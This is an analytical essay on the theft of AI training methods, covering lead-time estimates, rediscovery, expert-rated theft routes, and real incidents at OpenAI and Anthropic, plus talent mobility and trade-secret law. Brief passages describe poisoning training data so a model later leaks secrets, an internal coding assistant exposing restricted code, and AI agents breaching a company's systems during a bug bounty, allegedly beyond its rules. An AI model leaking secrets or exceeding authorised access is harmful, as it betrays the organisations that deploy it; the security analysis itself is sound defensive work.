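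The formula assumes, among other things, that savings multiply, so that a secret helps a rival as much as it helped the inventor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested widely used improvements on small models, first separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the combined improvements saved only 7.9-fold. A rival with good tricks of its own would probably get less than the full benefit from a stolen one.

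The formula also holds the rival's chips constant. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training compute for frontier models grows about fivefold a year. A rival that matched that growth and also improved its methods threefold a year would increase its effective compute 15-fold a year. At that rate, it could make up for lacking a method that halves the compute needed in about three months.

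The same formula gives the time a thief saves by stealing the method, if the thief can use it immediately. This estimate also depends on two assumptions that can be badly wrong: that the method saves as much on the thief's computers as on the inventor's, and that the thief wouldn't soon have found it anyway.

### A rival with a tenth of the compute

Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute, the rival has 1, and their methods are equally good. The leader then finds a way to train the same model with a third of the compute, and the rival steals it. The rival's effective compute rises from 1 to 3, or three tenths of the leader's original 10. If the leader uses the method too, its effective compute rises to 30 and the rival again has a tenth as much, whereas without the theft it would have had a thirtieth.

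Stealing methods therefore can't close a gap in chips. A rival can steal only the methods the leader has, and the leader will normally be using them already. To catch up, the rival needs more compute or better ideas of its own.

Gaps this large exist. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

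The rival's position may be worse than this arithmetic suggests, because some methods save more on large training runs than on small ones. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

They then extrapolated to the scale of training runs in 2023, about 10^22 operations. At that scale they could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM:

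- The switch to an early transformer gave 352-fold.
- A better division of compute between a larger model and more training data gave 3.7-fold.
- Everything that helped equally at all scales gave about 2.6-fold.

On a logarithmic scale, which is the natural one for gains that multiply, the two scale-dependent changes produced 88% of the total.

This result needs some caution because the largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, and Epoch AI's essay describes extrapolating from there to frontier scale as heroic. Ho and colleagues had also looked for a similar effect in their historical data and judged it negligible. The experiments are probably the better guide, since they vary design and scale separately, while the historical data combine many changes. But nobody has published the same comparison near frontier scale.

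If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a stolen method can be worth much less to the thief than to its inventor. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate how a method's benefit can depend on the size of the training run. A mixture of experts, the design DeepSeek used for V3, might reduce the compute needed 1.1-fold on a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold on a run of 10^25. If methods improve threefold a year, the same secret is worth about one month of progress to the small developer and 15 months to the large one.

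An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* presents a simple model as an extreme case of this idea. Capability equals training compute multiplied by either the quality of the methods or the training compute, whichever is smaller. Once a developer's methods are good enough for its available compute, better ones add nothing until it gets more chips. A thief in that position would gain nothing for now from stealing even the best methods. Real methods are unlikely to stop helping so abruptly.

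A method that pays off only in large training runs looks unimpressive in small ones, so a company with few chips will struggle to discover it. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A thief who learns which methods work at large scale doesn't have to repeat the experiments. The rivals with most to gain from theft are probably those with enough chips to use a large-scale method, but too few to have tested all the alternatives.

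### What makes an insight worth stealing

Compute savings are only part of what matters to a thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe insights by six properties. Four of them affect how easily an insight gets out:

- **Size:** how much information someone would have to remember or copy.
- **Access:** how many people need the insight to do their jobs.
- **Medium:** where it exists, such as in code, in a document or in somebody's memory.
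- **Observability:** whether outsiders can work it out from how the system behaves.

The other two affect the insight's value. Transferability is how well the insight works with other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or somebody else discovers it.

The transformer's attention mechanism can easily be explained in conversation and works in almost any language model. A company's complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too many to explain that way, and much of it is likely to suit only that company's computers. Outsiders can easily notice the idea of a reasoning model because the product reveals it, but a small adjustment to the training process may leave no visible trace in the finished model.

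Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong relationship between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. The most valuable insights may therefore lack the size and complexity that help protect model weights.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback illustrates the value of an early theft. An adversary that obtained the core techniques before they were published could have made every language model it trained afterward much more useful, and that advantage would have compounded from one generation to the next.

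The timing weakens this example. The public description they cite dates from 2017, and Epoch AI's essay suggests that the technique would have been a waste of time even on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. So a thief in 2016 would have had almost nothing to apply the method to, and it would have become public before it became valuable. The example works better if the stolen secret is the later, practical knowledge of how to apply the technique to large models.

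### How soon others find the same method

The lead-time formula doesn't account for the main objection to guarding methods, Ball's point that other people will discover them anyway. The formula gives the time a rival needs to make up for a missing secret through ordinary progress, but the rival may have the same idea next month.

Reasoning training is a good test of the formula. Epoch AI's essay cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some math and science benchmarks. Under the formula, a tenfold saving is worth 12 months if r is 10, and 25 months if r is 3. But Google and DeepSeek both released reasoning models within about four months of o1. They didn't need a year of ordinary progress, because o1 had already shown them which idea to pursue.

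The four months began with OpenAI's announcement, but the company had the method for some time before that. While OpenAI used it only internally, rivals had no product to study and less reason to believe the approach was worth a large investment. A developer can probably keep a method secret longest before releasing a product that uses it, when outsiders don't know to look for it.

Some evidence also suggests that matching a method's first results is easier than getting its full benefit. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist looked at each company's progress on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. OpenAI's progress became about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both speedups came from large-scale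 reasoning training, and that Anthropic got the benefit later.

If so, a company with plenty of chips and excellent researchers took about a year longer than OpenAI to get the full benefit, even though DeepSeek published a recipe during that time. That would be a good reason to protect detailed know-how even after the main idea is public. But the data are sparse, and others attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI help with programming.

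More generally, SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds the same cycle in each of three periods, which it calls early scaling, reasoning and agentic. One company jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. The article says that "nothing stays secret forever" and that the open question is how long it takes. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. Differences in chips explain part of that delay and distillation shortens it, so it doesn't measure how long secrets last. But it does make it hard to believe that American companies have kept many decisive methods to themselves for several years.

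Some simple ideas take longer to discover. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others published a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training data, but it put too little into data. A 2022 correction recommended increasing the two equally. That advice fits in one sentence, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023. Although every developer had a strong incentive to find the mistake, the field took about two years to publish a correction. The mistake may have lasted because it mattered little in small training runs.

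Someone may have found the method sooner and kept quiet. All such evidence is limited to cases that became public, so a method that a company has hidden for three years won't appear in any list of rediscoveries. The known cases therefore probably make secrets look more short-lived than they are.

Rediscovery also limits what a thief gains. Suppose a rival steals a method that triples its effective compute, and that it would have found on its own four months later. The rival has that advantage for four months, and afterwards keeps only the benefits of the models and experiments it completed early. If rediscovery is fast, a single theft therefore loses its value fairly quickly, but a spy who can report each new method as it appears remains valuable.

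### When AI systems do much of the research

Most of these estimates come from years when people did nearly all the research. AI systems now do a growing share of it, and in November 2026 OpenAI published data that some people read as a sign of much faster progress.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record of pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) explains that the measure is based on the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next in a text it hadn't seen. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, so a lower number means better predictions.

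overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76. Roughly speaking, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the record for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. The record covers 13 models and uses text from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

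OpenAI's methods may not be improving seven times as fast, because loss falls with more compute as well as with better methods. Raschka points out that OpenAI's chart doesn't give the compute behind each model. Without that, outsiders can't calculate r.

The slow period before the break may also explain a lot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another series of LessWrong comments, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Once OpenAI fixed the problem, in gw's account, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, on chips it already had. As support, gw cites OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition.

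That explanation seems at least as likely as a sudden jump in AI-driven research. If it's right, OpenAI had a stock of good pretraining ideas that it wasn't yet using in its best models, and a thief with enough chips could have used them first. This is the exception to the rule that a thief can't get ahead by stealing methods, and it makes ideas waiting for a training run especially worth guarding.

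The measurement is also open to doubt. Mowshowitz reports a concern that a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens might distort the comparison, and says OpenAI admits that the test text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR found no matching break in two broader measures of capability, and tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Kaplan adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that turned V3 into R1.

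Evidence from Anthropic points to a smaller acceleration. METR examined the company's research in October 2026 with unusual access to internal information. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The public can't check this very well because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic redacted it to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently doesn't think its rivals already know everything it knows, although any company would be cautious about publishing such material.

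Pachocki, by contrast, disclosed OpenAI's loss figures. He acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Such curves show a rival how good a company's models are, which is much less useful than knowing how the company trained them.

If research becomes twice as fast everywhere, the lead from any secret would last half as long. Methods that used to improve threefold in a year would improve ninefold, and the lead from a twofold saving would fall from 7.6 months to 3.8. Overfeed.news reports that Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If every major developer benefited from those advances, most individual secrets would quickly become obsolete.

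The outcome is different if only the leader speeds up. The r in the formula is the rival's rate of progress, which stays at 3 if the rival's AI systems aren't good enough to help much. A leader improving ninefold a year finds a threefold saving every six months, which the rival would need 12 months to find by itself. Stealing six months of the leader's discoveries would therefore save the rival a year, compared with six months before the speedup. The rival would still need enough compute to use the stolen methods, but methods would be most worth protecting in this situation, which is close to the one Aschenbrenner worried about.

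AI systems may also change the form that valuable secrets take. An improvement of 5% is worth only about 16 days to a rival whose methods improve threefold a year. Thirty such improvements, if they compounded fully, would be worth 16 months. If automated research mostly produces long lists of small gains, a rival will learn almost everything from a copy of the company's training code but very little from an overheard conversation.

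## How methods leak through code, documents, messages and meetings

Many training methods are small enough to pass on in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of someone sharing an insight on a 30-minute call. People speak at about 150 words a minute, or roughly 15 bytes of text per second. The table uses that rate to compare four things a spy might want. Its last column again assumes that the developer limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second.

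| What leaves the company | Approximate size | Time to read it aloud | Time to copy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page of notes | 3 kilobytes | 3 minutes | 0.003 seconds |
| Everything said in a 30-minute call | 27 kilobytes | 30 minutes | 0.03 seconds |
| 50,000 lines of training code | 2 megabytes | 37 hours | 2 seconds |
| Weights of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, at one byte each | 671 gigabytes | 1,400 years | 8 days |

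The weight file is more than 200 million times as large as the page of notes. Storing each weight less precisely would shrink the file, but not to a size anyone could memorize.

The table probably understates how much a conversation can reveal, because an expert listener fills in missing details. In late 2024, a researcher with a strong base model could have learned the main idea behind R1-Zero in a few seconds: score only the final answer and let the model write at length. The conversation wouldn't have supplied the data, the settings or the list of approaches that failed, so a thief would still want the documents and the code.

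Training code is much smaller than a weight file, so a limit on network traffic that delays the weights for a week lets the code through in two seconds. A laptop screen shows about fifty lines of code, or about two kilobytes, so a person who glances at a researcher's screen might learn one trick but not the whole pipeline.

Developers can keep weights on servers, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that anyone could isolate methods so completely. Restricting access to the code, for example, doesn't protect the slides that describe it.

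### RAND's catalog of routes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how a thief might obtain methods, starting from RAND's 2024 list of ways to steal weights. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They also held eight 45-minute interviews.

The experts judged, yes or no, whether each class of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, could use each route. The team combined their answers into a score from 1 to 5. The team scored defenses in a similar way, then compared the two sets of scores to find where the proposed protection was too weak or stronger than necessary. A high score for an attack therefore means that most of the experts thought it was feasible, though they might still have considered it difficult or rare.

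The finished catalog contains 44 routes in nine categories. All 38 routes from the weight study are there, along with six new ones.

| Category | What it covers | Routes | New for methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized code | Exploiting flaws in software | 3 | 0 |
| Stolen credentials | Misusing genuine passwords and keys | 3 | 0 |
| Undermined access controls | Defeating the login system itself | 2 | 0 |
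| Bypassed access controls | Wrong settings and less secure copies | 2 | 0 |
| AI-specific attacks | Attacks on or through AI models and tools | 5 | 1 |
| Human intelligence | Bribing, pressuring, planting or questioning people | 7 | 2 |
| Access to data or networks | Surveillance, eavesdropping and attacks on network equipment | 9 | 2 |
| Physical access | Taking, altering or looking at devices | 9 | 1 |
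| Supply chain | Attacks through vendors and outside software | 4 | 0 |

Five of the six new routes depend on what people say or what an attacker can see and hear: getting information from former employees, drawing it out of staff in conversation, conducting surveillance from outside, conducting surveillance from inside, and looking over someone's shoulder. The sixth is tampering with training data so that a model later helps leak secrets.

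The routes for stealing weights and methods overlap so much that much of the work that protects weights also protects methods. The main difference is how close a given route brings the thief to the goal. A recording from a bugged meeting could be enough for someone who wants a method, while someone who wants weights might use it to find out which engineer to target and would still have most of the work to do.

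### What worried the experts

Workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence (getting information from people) as the most serious threat. This includes bribery and planted staff, but participants also worried about employees who say too much in a casual conversation or a conference talk. Software can't do much to prevent such disclosures. Research culture makes the problem worse because scientists are used to answering technical questions from strangers who seem interested.

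The experts thought several routes were feasible even for RAND's weakest class of attacker, one person with a few days and $1,000. These include exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, deceived staff, and compromised open-source software. They work mainly because defenders make mistakes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a figure from RAND's earlier study that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes saved on the code-sharing site GitHub contain an unprotected password or key. A frontier AI company presumably has a lower rate, but it also makes a huge number of changes. The experts thought tampering with hardware was much harder for amateurs, since it usually requires physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer.

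Working away from the office adds to the risk. Researchers use their laptops at home, in shared offices, at conferences and on trips, where the company does not control the room or who is in it.

The AI tools that companies use internally are a newer concern. A coding assistant that can search the company's whole codebase might, without any attack, reveal material from a restricted project to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. Security staff at frontier companies have identified this as a growing risk. It has probably grown further since the 2025 workshop, because AI systems now do more of the research and need access to code for it.

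The panel was small and consisted mostly of security specialists. Four had expertise in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in human intelligence, three in hardware and only one in AI research. The panel was therefore better placed to judge how a spy might approach an employee than which ideas would be worth stealing.

The individual scores are also imprecise. If 20 randomly chosen experts split evenly on a question, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way, or roughly one step on a five-point scale, and these experts weren't chosen at random. The broad findings are more reliable, especially the one about insiders and human intelligence, which the experts overwhelmingly agreed were primary risks.

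They agreed much less about physical security. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought measures such as soundproofing were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted these measures were necessary or worth the cost.

### The break-in at OpenAI's forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The theft became public in July 2024 through a New York Times story, which also ran as The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The story relies on two anonymous sources, who said the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models.

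OpenAI's executives told employees about the break-in at a meeting in April 2023, but didn't tell the public or the FBI. According to the same two people, the executives decided against an announcement because the hacker hadn't taken any information about customers or partners. They also thought the hacker was a private person who, as far as they knew, had no links to any foreign state, so they didn't see a threat to national security.

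That second reason is not very reassuring, because a private individual who can't afford to train a large model can still sell or give away what they have learned. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that any thief without enough chips or engineers could pass an insight to a buyer who has them.

The damage from the theft is hard to judge. The forum may well have included discussion of how OpenAI built GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, when few companies could make anything comparable. But forum posts can range from full explanations of training techniques to routine complaints about computing clusters, and OpenAI hasn't published a list of what the hacker read. No public evidence connects the theft to a competitor's model.

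A stolen design can help a competitor without endangering anyone. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, was talking about misuse, not competition, when she told the Times in June 2024 that it probably wouldn't be hugely harmful to society if somebody else had the company's latest technology.

The break-in also helps explain why Aschenbrenner argued for guarding methods. He was at OpenAI when it happened, and afterwards he sent the board a memo saying the company wasn't doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said the stated reason was a leak of other information, but the real motive was political. The Star quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who denied that his security concerns had led to his departure.

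### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that someone had put it there around September 28. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the criminal complaint against an OpenAI engineer, whom the FBI arrested on October 9. The complaint alleges that meetings in the room often dealt with proprietary research, product plans and OpenAI's technical progress, and that he had no authority to attend them.

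The suspect in the OpenAI eavesdropping case is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations. The charge carries a maximum of five years in prison, and prosecutors do not have to show that he stole a trade secret or worked for a foreign government. He pleaded not guilty in November, and his trial is due to start in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), a Chinese news story based on CNBC's reporting.

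It is not publicly known what, if anything, the device captured. OpenAI found that its contents were encrypted. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence of a leak as of October 13. But OpenAI also told Forlini that the device could transfer data in a way meant to evade monitoring, so any recordings may have been sent elsewhere before it was found.

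OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The statement doesn't cover conversations, which the device was built to record. ABC News adds that the complaint doesn't explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings.

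If the dates are right, the device was in place for about two working days. Sixteen hours of continuous talk would be about 144,000 words, or less than a megabyte of text. Executives probably discuss which research projects are working and which deserve more chips, and spend little time on the settings of a training run. Knowing those priorities could still be valuable to a competitor, much as other companies learned which idea to pursue from OpenAI's announcement of o1.

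The case for espionage is weak so far. Federal officials called the arrest a matter of national security, and prosecutors pointed to the engineer's planned one-way trip to Saudi Arabia on October 12. On November 24, however, a judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defense had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that it was wrong to assume their investigation was over.

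Whatever the motive, the discovery gives some support to the experts in RAND's study who wanted physical protection. Forlini reports that a specialized OpenAI team that looks for surveillance equipment found the device during a sweep of the room. Soundproof walls would not have helped, since the device was already inside.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

The third case was partly a test. Cathedral, a startup founded by former members of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting office, sells AI security tools to government and business. In 2026 it took part in Anthropic's bug bounty program, which invites outsiders to find and report security flaws. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) states that Cathedral's AI agents reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours.

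凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) gives both sides' accounts in a Chinese summary of reporting by the Washington Post, which had seen a draft of Cathedral's report. Cathedral said the data it reached included meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models. It argued that weaknesses in ordinary office software could endanger the infrastructure of the most advanced organizations, and that American companies should treat the result as a warning.

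Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, human resources and IT systems. It said these parts held some business contact details and basic account records. It also said Cathedral had not reached customers' messages to its models, the models' replies, its AI systems' code or any weights. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws.

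Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the program's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to a minimum.

The two companies disagree mainly about how serious the intrusion was, and both have commercial reasons for their positions. An alarming result helps Cathedral sell security tools, while Anthropic needs its customers to trust it. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request and thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. He said outside applications connected to a company's systems are a risk everywhere, but Anthropic could have managed its vendors better.

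The Slack conversations matter most to anyone interested in training methods. Two researchers can explain a technique in a chat without sharing any code, so Anthropic's assurance about code and weights doesn't settle whether Cathedral saw anything valuable. The public accounts don't describe how technical the conversations were.

Anthropic said that Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the 12 hours may cover only the route that worked. The failed attempt is modest evidence that Anthropic's own software is harder to break into than the commercial tools around it. It isn't direct evidence about the servers that hold the weights, because Cathedral may never have tried to reach them.

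### Leaks that nobody reports

In all three cases, someone accessed internal communications or allegedly tried to record them, and no company reported losing weights. This fits RAND's view that messages and meetings are easier targets. It doesn't show that methods leak more often than weights, because three incidents involving internal communications can't establish how often other things leak. RAND's 2024 study had already counted at least one permanent leak of a leading model's weights.

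The way these cases came to light is another reason for caution, because a skilled spy might never have been discovered in any of the same ways. Cathedral intended to report what it found. OpenAI's security team happened to sweep the right room two days after the device went in. The forum break-in stayed private for more than a year, until two people talked to a reporter.

Companies also have little reason to announce the theft of a method. OpenAI's executives kept the forum break-in private partly because no customer data was stolen, and the same reasoning would apply to most thefts of research. An announcement would embarrass the company and might show other thieves where to look.

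Leaks of methods are probably also harder to notice than leaks of weights. A remark at dinner leaves no trace on the company's network, and the person who made it may not realize that it gave anything away. Public cases therefore probably undercount lost methods more than lost weights, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

A competitor's products reveal little about whether a method leaked. If the competitor releases a model that uses a similar technique a few months later, it may have stolen the idea, read about it or worked it out itself, and the argument over R1 showed how hard it is for outsiders to tell which.

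## Researchers as carriers of methods

A company that wants a rival's method can hire someone who has used it. Even without bringing any files, the new employee may save the company months of failed experiments, and such hiring is usually legal.

### What a document leaves out

Much of what a researcher brings to a new lab is tacit knowledge, things people know how to do but haven't written down and perhaps couldn't. In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser and found that none succeeded from written sources alone. The ones that got it working had been in touch with people who had already built one.

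Training a large model takes similar know-how. During a long run, the model's prediction error sometimes jumps, which engineers call a loss spike. The team then has to decide whether to wait, change a setting, or go back to an earlier saved copy of the weights and lose the work done since. DeepSeek reported that V3's training had no spikes it couldn't recover from and needed no such rollback, and it published many of its settings. But a team with different chips and data will run into different problems, and someone who has watched a dozen large runs will probably diagnose them faster than someone who has only read DeepSeek's report.

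Researchers also learn which ideas aren't worth testing. Many techniques that improve small models don't work on large ones, and a researcher who has seen fifty of them fail will remember many without notes.

All this makes a stolen document less useful on its own and an experienced researcher more useful. That may be changing, because AI agents that run experiments can leave detailed logs of what they tried and what happened. Some of what used to be only in researchers' heads is now in files that a thief can copy.

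### Keeping secrets in and keeping talent in

Some people argue that America's lead in AI consists mainly of its people. Companies say something similar about themselves. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Anthropic's October filing for its stock-market listing, in which the company told investors that "talent is one of our most important advantages".

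One possible response is to protect secrets by vetting and monitoring researchers, limiting what each of them knows, and restricting where they can work next. Another is to retain researchers through good pay, easy visas and a workplace they don't want to leave. The first approach can undermine the second, because intrusive checks and restricted access give researchers another reason to take a job elsewhere.

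The right balance between protecting secrets and retaining researchers depends partly on how long secrets last. If rivals rediscover most methods within months, a company's secrets quickly lose value, while the people who can find the next methods remain valuable. The rapid spread of reasoning training therefore favors retaining researchers, though the case is weaker for know-how that takes a year or more to reproduce.

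### Where DeepSeek's authors trained

If the methods travel with people, it matters where DeepSeek's people came from. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, Zegart and Johnston (2025) reconstructed the careers of people credited on five DeepSeek papers, from the company's first language model in January 2024 to R1. They used the institutions listed in OpenAlex, a public catalog of research publications. Of the 223 people credited, they found profiles for 211 and affiliations for 201.

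| Affiliation | Authors | Share of the 201 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese institutions only, throughout their careers | 111 | 55% |
| A Chinese institution at some point | 197 | 98% |
| A US institution at some point | 49 | 24% |
| A Chinese institution in 2025 | 171 | 85% |
| A US institution in 2025 | 15 | 7% |

Of the 49 researchers with American experience, 31 had spent only one year in the United States. The 31 authors who worked on all five papers were more international. Zegart and Johnston had affiliation data for 28 of them, and half of those 28 had spent time at institutions outside China, including eight in the United States.

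The overall pattern has held since. Two more papers, the latest from April 2026, have brought the pool to 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) have only ever been at Chinese institutions.

These figures are rough because the authors include data labelers and staff who handle business and legal compliance, as well as people who design training methods. The catalog also omits anyone who studied or worked abroad without publishing.

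Matching people by name probably causes errors in the other direction. The American affiliations in the study include Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer center, which are unlikely employers for DeepSeek engineers. The study also records DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, but according to published accounts he studied at Zhejiang University and then worked in Chinese finance. The catalog has most likely merged some authors with other researchers of the same name. This adds foreign affiliations, so the true share who never left China could well be higher than 55%.

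They would also add citations, which makes it hard to interpret another finding, that the authors with American experience were more accomplished, with a median of 565 citations compared with 249 for the whole group.

Zegart and Johnston conclude that America trains researchers and then fails to keep them, since only seven of the 49 moved from China to the United States and stayed. But a sample of DeepSeek authors can't show how many people America keeps, because it leaves out anyone who, for example, came from China to study and then took a job at OpenAI. Measuring retention would require starting with everyone who came to study and counting how many stayed.

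The study is more useful as evidence about keeping secrets from leaving a company. An American company can vet, monitor and restrict only its own staff, and hardly anyone on DeepSeek's papers seems to have worked for a leading American AI developer. The study lists 65 American institutions, mostly universities. Google is the only frontier developer among them and accounts for one author, so even perfect control over OpenAI's staff would have affected almost none of these researchers.

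This means China has plenty of people who can use a leaked method or discover it themselves. Leaks through people are still possible, because a single informant could pass a method to a team that has never left Hangzhou.

Zegart and Johnston want America to compete harder for researchers and improve its science and math teaching. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, published a policy brief with the same advice. Zegart and Johnston's study, the best-known one of DeepSeek's researchers, therefore supports keeping talent in the country but gives little support to tighter secrecy.

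### Changing jobs

Researchers often move between American developers. In the summer of 2025 Meta set up a Superintelligence Lab and recruited from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Apple. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed this and said very large packages were for a small number of senior posts. Several of Meta's hires had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, including o1.

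The sums are similar to the value Amodei put on a secret that fits in a few lines of code, but Meta was probably paying largely for what the researchers might discover next. If it had wanted only what OpenAI already knew, the first hire from a given project would have been worth a great deal and the next few much less, yet Meta hired several.

Whatever the motive, departures on this scale make it hard to keep a method secret for long. Suppose 50 people understand a method and each has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that all of them stay that year is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about half a percent. If only ten people understand it, the chance is 35%. Most who leave won't disclose anything they shouldn't, but their new employers still benefit from their experience.

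When researchers move between American AI companies, they reduce one company's lead over another without directly helping China. These moves may even help the United States as a whole, because good methods spread to more companies with the chips to use them. But a method that five companies know can leak from any of them, so it is only as well protected as it is at the least careful company.

### What trade-secret law can and cannot do

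Companies can't rely on the law to stop this. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people don't know it. A developer that lets every employee and contractor read its training notes may have no case. Access limits and confidentiality agreements therefore help prevent leaks and make it possible to sue over them.

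The law doesn't protect a company from rivals who have the same idea or who work out a method from a product they obtained lawfully. If DeepSeek discovered o1's method by itself, OpenAI had no claim.

Trade secret law doesn't protect an employee's general skill and experience. An engineer's skill at diagnosing loss spikes belongs to the engineer, while the exact settings of an unreleased model probably belong to the company. It is less clear who owns knowledge of what failed. Courts have sometimes treated it as a secret, but it makes no sense to order a researcher to repeat an experiment he knows won't work.

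In many places, an employer can partly close this gap with a non-compete clause, which temporarily bars a departing employee from working for a rival. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, treats almost all such clauses as void. The federal act also doesn't let a court keep someone out of a job merely because of what that person knows. Companies can still enforce a promise not to disclose specific secrets.

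A one-year non-compete would last longer than many training methods stay secret, so California's general refusal to enforce such clauses matters a lot. But enforcing them would also keep the people who make the discoveries from working in the field, and the freedom to change employers is part of what attracts researchers to California.

The remaining option is to sue. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* cites attorneys who say companies are turning to trade secret suits because competition for AI engineers is fierce and other legal protection for AI technology is limited. A patent, for example, would require the company to publish the method.

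### xAI's suits

Lawsuits by Elon Musk's company xAI show how hard it is to win such a case against a competitor. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging a wider effort to get xAI's secrets by hiring its staff.

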